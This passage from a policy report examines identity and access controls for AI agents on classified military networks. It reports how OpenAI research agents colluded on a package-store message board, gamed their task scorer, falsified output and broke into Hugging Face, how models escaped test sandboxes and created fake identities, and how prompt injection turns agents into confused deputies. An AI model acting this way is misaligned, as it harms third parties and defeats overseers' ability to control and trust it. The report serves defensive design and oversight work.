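The signing keys did more damage than any single token could, because an agent with a signing key can create new administrator tokens instead of relying on a stolen one. Revoking those tokens one by one achieves little until someone replaces the key. The agents had also created 22 administrator accounts in OpenAI's systems. Staff removed them on July 20, but regularly comparing accounts with a registry of approved agents could have exposed them sooner.

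Speed was another problem, because the agents went from running code on one worker to administrator-level access on several clusters in under 13 hours. The Pentagon usually allows up to two business days to remove high-risk access. July 11 was a Saturday, so a system owner who noticed at once could have waited until Tuesday and still met that limit, but the attack would have ended by then. OpenAI didn't learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the breach, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It had received an earlier warning on June 27, when a monitoring tool detected agents probing the research network, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

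### Misleading the real agent

Prompt injection changes what an agent does with its credential without stealing the credential. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 papers and sorts the attacks by how much access the attacker needs. An outsider who can't reach the planning agent may still be able to change data it reads, even if only a number. If someone tripled Site C's reported fuel consumption, the planning agent might send Site B's fuel to Site C without being instructed to.

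Someone who can write to the agent directly can add a harmful instruction to a legitimate request. An attacker with access to the agent's internals can do more. For example, they can put a false note in its memory that affects every later job, or train the model to misbehave when a particular phrase appears in its input. Kim and colleagues consider internal access the most dangerous kind but the least practical to get.

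Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an early version of this problem. A compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, was running on a shared computer. It had permission to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory held the computer's billing records. A user who had no permission to write there told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write to that file and let it overwrite the billing records.

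The compiler was a deputy with two sources of authority, its own and the user's, and it used its own to carry out the user's request. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. Under this scheme, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the user did not have.

The Five Eyes agencies describe a modern version in a hypothetical scenario. An organization lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews those permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to make the agent change contracts and approve payments. No alarm goes off, and the logs look legitimate because the trusted agent took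 each action.

In another of their scenarios, the attacker is an employee outside the privileged IT group. The agent installs security updates and can write almost anywhere on the company's computers. The employee asks it to apply a patch and, "while you are at it", clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, which destroys evidence.

Delegation controls can stop the employee from deleting the logs. If the system allows only what both the user and the agent may do, it refuses the request because the employee has no right to delete them. This rule is close to Hardy's remedy, but it is weaker against text planted in a consumption report, because the text's author never appears as a caller. The planning agent acts on the text under Ortiz's authority, and Ortiz may well have the right to do what the attacker wants. Her task grant still sets an outer limit, so the planted text could redirect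 four tankers but not forty.

Identity controls can also cover the data. If each site's clerk signed the consumption report, the planning agent's software could reject a report from anyone else, and investigators could find out who entered a false figure. Signing doesn't block a harmful report if the clerk is the attacker or copied the text from somewhere else.

An attacker can also use an injection to steal credentials. The OpenID Foundation describes demonstrations in which the security firm Invariant Labs used malicious tools to extract login keys and configuration files through two popular AI applications. Some such tools behave harmlessly at first and change later, so checking a tool only at installation isn't enough. Keeping the agent's private key in a security chip or a separate program is safer. An attacker could still trick the model into misusing the key, but the model couldn't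 reveal it because it can't read it.

Checks on tool calls don't remove the risk either, since more than a quarter of the long, multi-step attacks tried against ToolFence still succeeded. That test used a model from 2025. Newer models may resist better, but attackers can also use them to write their attacks. The OpenID Foundation argues that even a model that resisted every injection would be a risk if it had excessive privileges or credentials that nobody could audit.

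### Agents that exceed their intended access

An agent may also misuse its access because doing so helps it finish the job. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of an agent that has to keep a system running as much as possible and, acting within its permissions, turns off security updates to avoid restarts.

No human attacker was behind the agents that attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines why the agents did it. Two of the researchers work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety lab. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

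OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. One agent set up a message board inside the store from which agents downloaded software packages, and about 1,200 agents used it. They worked together on ways to trick the program that scored their tasks. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked. Agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but took part because they thought the information would help the group.

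The message board shows a limit of least privilege. Many agents had shared one credential for the package store. After an earlier compromise, OpenAI removed that credential from new research jobs on July 5 and 6, but by July 8 agents were leaving each other messages again. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages. Permission to download software was in practice also permission to communicate. Separate identities would have helped investigators establish which agent wrote each message, but closing the channel required a store that kept its users' activity apart.

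Some agents also deliberately falsified output, which appeared in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent. The falsifications that investigators found were small tests, meant to fool the scoring program rather than people. Falsified output makes a log unreliable whatever the motive, so the service that receives a request should keep its own record, out of the agent's reach.

The investigation has limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and couldn't run the main model. OpenAI could remove confidential material, though the researchers say nothing important to their conclusions was missing. They looked only at agents that used the board, so the count of 700 attackers can't show how often agents in general attack. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6 percent of the agents used the board. The main model was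 unusual, since OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and never intended to release it. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. Both models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products.

Anthropic has tested the same tendency under more controlled conditions. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful outside. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes 26 types of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait was a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. Some instructions added urgency, but none told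 the model to leave the sandbox or allowed it to use what was outside. A second, stronger sandbox protected real systems.

Two sets of results are public. On November 10, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported how often models used credentials or files from outside. The figures in the second set, published two weeks later, are lower, probably because they count only use without a reasonable justification, though Anthropic may also have changed the test.

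| Model | Used outside credentials or files, from Pogorelec | Used outside resources without justification, from 杨 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Not reported | 12.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

The improvement is large, and Anthropic doesn't fully know what caused it. The newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios, though they mostly went no further. On a military network that is only partly reassuring, because an agent that opens a file it shouldn't see has already caused a security incident, even if it never uses the contents.

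The team designed every scenario to be tempting, so these percentages aren't rates for ordinary work. They might also be too low. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

Giving agents a plain description of the sandbox and its rules, and telling them to stop and report any missing permission, cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68 to 96 percent. Adding a way to report weaknesses and a check on each action before it ran brought unjustified use to zero for five models and to 0.1 percent for Mythos 5. Although an instruction isn't an access control, it takes little effort to write, and Ortiz could give the planning agent one today.

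The identity control most relevant to these tests is to leave no usable credentials where an agent could find them. SPIRE, for example, removes the need for password files, but it can't prevent an agent from misusing its own key.

In another test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and used them to submit malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub. Enrollment would make fake identities harder to create on a military network than on a public website, where anyone can open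 an account. A made-up officer has no personnel record and can't get a certificate without deceiving an issuer.

In four other cases, Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. The company that built the tests had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left the tests connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no other cases as severe. In most of those transcripts, the model probably had no chance to reach a real system, so four in 481 million isn't a meaningful rate. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents because it left out some tests that also had internet access.

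### How far the evidence applies to classified networks

Almost all of this evidence comes from companies and laboratories. A classified network with no internet connection removes several of these routes. An agent on SIPRNet can't search the web for exposed passwords, attack an outside company or load a tool from a public website. A foreign thief with a stolen token also has to get onto the network before using it.

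The tests also differ from military work because, in most of these incidents, the models had their safeguards off and were told to attack something. An agent that drafts supply orders has less reason to look for passwords. Army Cyber Command's projects are closer to the tests. An agent built to enter an adversary's systems would presumably also run without safeguards that refuse such work. Its operators would also want it to be persistent, as OpenAI had trained its research model to be.

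An agent may also be less isolated than its operators believe. OpenAI and the company that built Anthropic's tests both mistakenly believed that their agents had no open route to the internet. The department separates its networks much more strictly than in either case, but its gateways and shared services also depend on people configuring them correctly.

Three problems remain even if the separation is perfect.

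The employee who asked for clean firewall logs needed only permission to talk to the agent. An insider with a clearance and a grievance could misuse an agent on SIPRNet in the same way, and the agent may find records much faster than the insider could alone.

**Poisoned documents.** Intelligence analysts bring intercepted messages, captured papers and text from foreign websites onto their networks, and an adversary who expects an agent to read this material can plant instructions in it. The gateways between networks can scan for malicious code, but an instruction in ordinary English looks like any other sentence. Isolating the network makes it harder for an agent following planted instructions to send secrets out, but the agent could still omit a warning from a commander's summary.

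**Linked agents.** OpenAI's agents needed only one shared service to find each other, and a classified network has shared drives, databases and software stores. Agents on that network may run on commercial models, since the department now has agreements to use them in classified settings. Those models would still have the tendencies they learned in training. No comparable results from a classified network are public, so it is unknown whether agents there would behave like those in the tests.

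### Many agents with one model or one orchestrator

A thousand agents that share a model are likely to make the same mistakes, while a thousand human clerks would probably make different ones. A planted instruction that misleads one agent may mislead any other that reads it, which weakens the common safeguard of having a second agent check the first. If two agents each missed 5 percent of planted instructions, independently of each other, both would miss the same instruction in 0.25 percent of cases. If they shared a model and always failed on the same texts, that figure would be 5 percent. Using a different model for the check might lower it, but giving the agents separate identities and certificates would not.

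Rare behavior can also become routine when many agents are running. In a document on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that one kind of overreach, aimed at finishing the user's task, occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of the model responses it monitored. At that rate, if 1,000 agents each produced 7,200 responses a day, there could be up to 720 cases daily.

An orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to others, concentrates the risk further. If it can issue credentials to an agent that reads email and to one that makes payments, whoever controls the orchestrator can read email and make payments. The OpenID Foundation calls this privilege accumulation and warns that it happens when systems don't narrow a token's permissions at each step. An orchestrator should therefore be able to pass on narrow grants without being able to use them all itself.

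Some of OpenAI's agents became coordinators without anyone appointing them. One sent roughly 10 percent of all the assignments on the message board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with it. It had no formal authority over the others, so its influence would not have appeared in a log of delegations. Other agents followed its requests because the requests seemed useful, and they used their own access to carry them out. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined in.

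Shutting down so many agents takes work. OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face breach on July 20. It reported on July 23 that it had stopped every job using that family of models, then found another version still running and stopped it on July 29. A military registry that recorded which model each agent used would make such a search faster. But if most of a headquarters' agents used the same model, suspending it would stop the fuel planning and all the other work those agents did, and the staff would need a way to do that work without them.

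## Can existing identity standards be extended to agents?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face relied on exposed tokens and leftover signing keys, which security engineers have warned about for decades. They also used permission to install software as a way to send each other messages, which access systems rarely guard against. Specialists disagree about which kind of failure should guide the design of identity systems for agents, so they also disagree about whether to extend the existing standards or replace them.

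### Old mistakes or a new problem

Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST argued in August 2026 that many of the identity problems in agent systems are old. People share their logins with agents, give them keys that last for years, grant them broad access, run them under local user accounts and rely too heavily on human approval. Existing standards address much of this. OAuth can issue short-lived tokens for a single service, and SPIFFE can give each agent its own name and key. An organization that doesn't use these tools has little reason to expect better results from new ones.

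Fisher and Galluzzo accept that the standards have to evolve, and some of that work is under way. In September, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. But Fisher and Galluzzo's post lists bad practices without counting incidents, so it can't show what share of failures the existing standards would prevent.

A standard is also of little use until products support it. According to the OpenID Foundation, the problem is the gap between the detailed answers agents need from identity systems and what organizations have deployed. The Defense Department has had this trouble with automated certificate renewal, which failed its operational tests even though it had a published standard. This weakens the case for new standards at least as much as the case for existing ones, since the department would have to buy, approve and install products that support the new standards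 from scratch.

ATARC, a working group of government and industry specialists, takes the opposite view. In its April 2026 guide, the group predicts that current identity systems "will break" because agents work at machine speed, start other agents and need permissions that change by the second. It tells agencies that "patching won't work" and advises them to require decentralized identifiers for all agents in production. Several of the group's members work for companies that sell identity products, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

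The group's unsourced traffic estimate is weak support for this, and new identifiers wouldn't reduce the traffic anyway, because services would still have to check a signature each time. Its better argument is that existing systems can establish what software is running, but a service also needs to know who is acting, on whose authority, for what purpose and for how long.

A comment under NIST's post, from someone at the company Hushmesh, gives a stronger reason to start over rather than extend existing standards. A service that accepts another organization's agent also has to trust that organization's administrators, key storage and policy software. If the agent relies on agents from three more organizations, the service has to trust those organizations too, usually without its operators knowing.

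### How decentralized identifiers and verifiable credentials work

A decentralized identifier (DID) is a name that its holder can create without asking an authority. The planning agent in the fuel example could get one like this:

1. The agent's software generates a key pair.
2. It publishes a short document that contains the DID and the public key. The DID's "method", which is part of the name, specifies where to find the document.
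3. When the agent contacts the stock database, the database looks up the document and uses the public key to check that the agent holds the matching private key.

One method puts the document on an ordinary website, so whoever controls the site controls the identity. Another builds the public key into the name, which avoids the lookup, but the agent then needs a new name whenever it changes keys. Others use a shared ledger that many organizations maintain.

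Anyone can create a DID, including an intruder, so by itself it shows only that the same key holder has come back. A verifiable credential supplies the facts. It is a list of claims about the holder, signed by an issuer. A simplified one might look like this:

```
{
  "issuer":    "Army software test office",
  "subject":   "DID of the planning agent",
  "claims":    { "version": 3,
                 "tested for": "Secret network",
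                 "sponsor": "Capt. Ortiz" },
  "expires":   "December 31",
  "signature": "..."
}
```

The agent stores the credential and presents it when a service asks. The service checks the issuer's signature, the expiry date and whether the issuer has withdrawn the credential. It also has the agent sign a random number, so that a thief can't use a copy of the credential.

A decentralized identifier (DID) does close to what a certificate does, and the service still has to decide which issuers to trust. ATARC describes DIDs as verifiable "without a central authority" but adds that federal ones would operate within approved trust frameworks. Its recommended design includes a federal DID registry and a root certification authority, so it has much of the structure of a public key infrastructure (PKI).

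Verifiable credentials do have an advantage in selective disclosure, which lets an agent reveal some claims and withhold others. In one method, the issuer combines each claim with a random value, hashes the result and signs the list of hashes. The agent then reveals only the claims it chooses, with their random values, and the service recomputes those hashes. The planning agent could show an ally that it had passed the Army's tests without naming Captain Ortiz, whereas an ordinary certificate would show the ally everything in it.

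ATARC also recommends zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. For example, an agent could prove that its clearance is high enough without giving the level. Some of the leading schemes, including BBS signatures, use elliptic curves that a large quantum computer could break, so they would be a poor fit for networks that NSA wants to move to ML-DSA-87. The hash-based method doesn't have this problem, because the issuer can sign the list with any algorithm.

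A lasting identifier can also reveal more than its holder intends. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), an identity-standards consultant worries that services could link a person's activities by comparing what their agents present. Similarly, if a brigade's planning agent showed the same DID to a fuel contractor, a trucking company and an ally's air force, the three could combine their records and infer that an operation was coming. The agent could use a different DID with each partner, but investigators would then need a protected register linking those DIDs.

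On US military networks, an agent with a DID would still need a certificate, because the 2024 access instruction requires software that acts as a user to have one from the department's PKI. Administrators would have to keep the two identities consistent.

### Is OAuth too coarse for agents?

ATARC argues in its guide that OAuth's permissions are too broad and that OAuth can't distinguish an agent's actions from a person's in audit records. The guide cites only the base OAuth standard, from 2012.

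ATARC gives the example of a scope, or permission label, such as "read data" for an agent that needs only the Finance office's quarterly budget reports from the last 90 days. An administrator could create a label for that exact combination, but would need a separate label for each other combination of office and period.

NIST points out that concern about coarse scopes led to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension that the IETF published in 2023. The program that wants access sends a structured description instead of a label. ATARC's example could become:

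```
{
  "type":      "budget-report",
  "actions":   ["read"],
  "office":    "Finance",
  "frequency": "quarterly",
  "max_age":   "90 days"
}
```

The "type" field determines which other fields the request may contain. The authorization server compares the request with its policy and, if the policy requires approval, shows the request to a person. It then attaches the approved details to the token for the service to enforce.

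The first complaint is therefore no longer true of OAuth itself, but it may still be true of a particular agency's software, because the extension works only if both the authorization server and the service support it. Each service's owner also defines its own types, so if the Army calls a field "tankers" and the Air Force calls it "vehicles", somebody has to translate between them.

The complaint about audit records is partly right, because token exchange can record both the user and the agent but doesn't have to. Otsuka and colleagues rate OAuth as a partial solution for a related reason. It handles a single delegation well, but they found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of delegations.

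ATARC makes a stronger case against SAML, an older standard that many government systems use for single sign-on. Otsuka and colleagues also conclude that SAML fails for agents, because it assumes a person with a browser and a long session. But an agency can replace SAML with OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, without adopting DIDs.

| What a service may need | OAuth in 2012 | OAuth with later extensions | Verifiable credentials |
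|---|---|---|---|
| Exact limits on access | Short labels only | Rich Authorization Requests | Possible, if the parties agree on the fields |
| Both the agent and the person it acts for | No standard token field | Optional, through token exchange | Possible, with a credential for each grant |
| Protection against stolen copies | Mostly none | DPoP or certificate-bound tokens | Yes, if the agent also signs a random number |
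| No more facts than it needs | Depends on the token | A separate token for each service | Selective disclosure |
| Assurance about what the agent will do | No | No | No |

For agents inside one organization, the extensions to existing standards cover most of what ATARC wants. The case for verifiable credentials is stronger between organizations, where an agent may need to prove a few facts to a service that has no connection to the agent's home authorization server.

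Engineers are also proposing new protocols. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals, both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth. An IETF working group is developing a third protocol, AIMS. In April, Otsuka and colleagues described AIMS as a draft that mostly combines existing standards and had unfinished security sections. A military buyer who chose one of these protocols today could find that few other systems support it.

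### What identity can't govern

None of these formats determines what an agent does within its permissions. Otsuka and colleagues make the strongest published version of this argument. They define an AI agent's identity as a continuing relationship between what someone declared the agent to be and what observers see it do, so a credential can establish only the declaration. They list five gaps in current systems, including checking an agent's intent and tracing responsibility through repeated delegation, and say that more engineering alone won't close them.

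For example, suppose Ortiz lets the planning agent choose between Site B and Site C. A more detailed token could rule out the wrong site only if she already knew which one needed the fuel, and finding that out is the agent's job.

They are less convincing when they emphasize that a model can give different outputs for the same input. An agent that always gave the same output for a given input could still make a bad plan from a report it had never seen. The harder problem is that the agent meets situations nobody tested, and it can act on a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices.

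They also conclude that identity systems for people can't be extended to agents, which need a design "from first principles". That doesn't follow from the limits of credentials, because if no credential can predict behavior, a completely new kind can't either. They themselves consider SPIFFE ready for use, and it issues ordinary certificates in a format decades older than today's agents.

Permissions still limit the damage from a bad choice, but whichever standard it adopts, the brigade also needs testing, monitoring and a person who checks the most important choices. ATARC's guide recommends continuous monitoring, and NIST's project includes tracking the data an agent used, so the two sides are closer on this point than their language suggests.

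### Who should run the system?

Douglas Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, wants agencies to start with "a common identity system". Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) reports his speech at a Defense Intelligence Agency conference in Tampa on August 10. Cossa said zero trust had aimed to give each user as little access as possible, whereas an agent must have everything it needs to work independently. He did not see how to reconcile the two without a shared way to identify people, devices and agents.

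The article describes the requirement as a digital "birth certificate" for agents. Like a birth certificate, the record could state an agent's origins, including who built it, when, from which model and for which sponsor. But a birth certificate doesn't prove that its holder is the person it names, and it doesn't change as that person grows up. An agent's record would need a link to a private key, and someone would have to update it whenever the model or tools changed.

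Cossa's office planned to begin testing an identity service in working environments in autumn 2026. The office has published no results. Cossa also said that fine-grained access control would become one of the intelligence community's newest "services of common concern", which one part of the community provides to the rest.

ATARC recommends dividing the work between the federal government and individual agencies. The federal government would run the DID registry, the root authority and a directory where agents find services, and would set minimum security policies. Each agency would keep its own register of agents, issue credentials for its own missions and make its own access decisions. Agreements between agencies would cover the rest. American birth certificates work somewhat like this, because states and cities issue them and other states and cities accept them.

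| | One common service | Central root, agency issuers | Separate systems with agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the main service fails | Agents in every agency stop as their credentials expire | Agencies can't add issuers, but existing ones keep working | Only one agency's agents stop |
| If an attacker takes over an issuer | The attacker can create agents for any agency | The attacker can create agents for that agency, or for any agency if it is the root | The attacker can create agents for that agency |
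| Cutting off an agent everywhere | One order, if services check for it | The agency revokes, and the others must check its list | The agency must notify each partner |
| Meaning of "approved for Secret" | One definition | A shared minimum, plus agency rules | Each pair of agencies negotiates it |

Central control helps in an emergency. Adm. Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said he wants to learn of a compromise "in minutes and not months" and to have networks that defend themselves. A common service could cut off a hijacked agent everywhere with one order, but a false alarm, or an attacker with access to that service, could also cut off every legitimate agent.

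Spreading authorization over several systems doesn't always make it more reliable. Suppose each authorization server works 99.9 percent of the time, so it is down for about 9 hours a year. A job that needs one server can't run for those 9 hours, while a job that needs servers in three agencies can't run for about 26, if the servers fail independently. The federated design has smaller failures, but an agent that works across agencies may run into more of them.

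Agencies can use the same identity standard while each runs its own accounts. Websites, for example, all use the same certificate format, though many companies issue the certificates. NIST's concept paper includes a standard called SCIM, which automates creating, updating and removing accounts across systems. With a common format like this, the Army could tell the Air Force that it had removed an agent.

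The best compromise is probably for agencies to issue their own credentials in a common format and under common minimum rules, with the root authority limiting each issuer to its own agency's names. Operators can keep the root's key offline, since they need it only to approve issuers. A DID registry is harder to protect this way because it has to stay online if services look up an agent's key there on every connection. An attacker who can change the registry's entries can substitute keys for any agent. Local copies would keep services working during an outage, but the services might then accept a key that the agent had already replaced.

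### What NIST's project could settle

NIST took comments on its concept paper from February 5 to April 2, 2026, and received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announced a November talk by Galluzzo. Fisher and Galluzzo drew the topics of their August post partly from those comments. A second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

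The institute's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, has also published a summary of the comments on an online resource hub. The demonstration is still only planned, and the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the status as "Soliciting Comments" and invites feedback on a rolling basis. The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the center used to write "AI", though the concept paper keeps its old title.

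Responses to a separate NIST request about securing agents suggest that many organizations fall between the two camps. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) found a consensus among them that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Some companies that respond to NIST also have products to promote. SpruceID, for example, sells verifiable-credential technology, and it argued in its response to the concept paper that access policies should themselves be signed documents that any system can verify.

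The concept paper lists OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE among its candidate standards. It does not list DIDs or verifiable credentials, though NIST invites other suggestions. The project would use commercially available products and produce a practice guide. Its proposed use cases are office work, security analysis and software development inside one organization. The first phase would exclude external agents from untrusted sources.

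That scope could tilt the result. OAuth and SPIFFE work best inside one organization, while verifiable credentials are most useful between organizations, so a demonstration inside a single company could succeed without testing ATARC's best case. Two organizations with separate identity services would make a fairer test. They could run something like the fuel job twice, once with OAuth and its extensions and once with verifiable credentials, and measure:

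- whether products from different vendors enforce the four-tanker limit
- whether the final log identifies Ortiz and both agents
- how long a revocation takes to reach the other organization
- how much delay and administrative work each design adds

A demonstration could also measure how often an agent misuses access it is authorized to use, but the result would apply only to the model and kind of work tested. A commander would still have to decide how many such errors to accept and whether to repeat the test when the model changes.

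Other disagreements are about authority and responsibility, so no test can resolve them. Officials have to decide who runs the root, whether one agency must accept agents that another has approved, and who is liable when an approved agent causes harm. ATARC also asks whether an agent's memory is a federal record. If it is, an agency may have to preserve notes that its security staff want to erase after revoking the agent's access.
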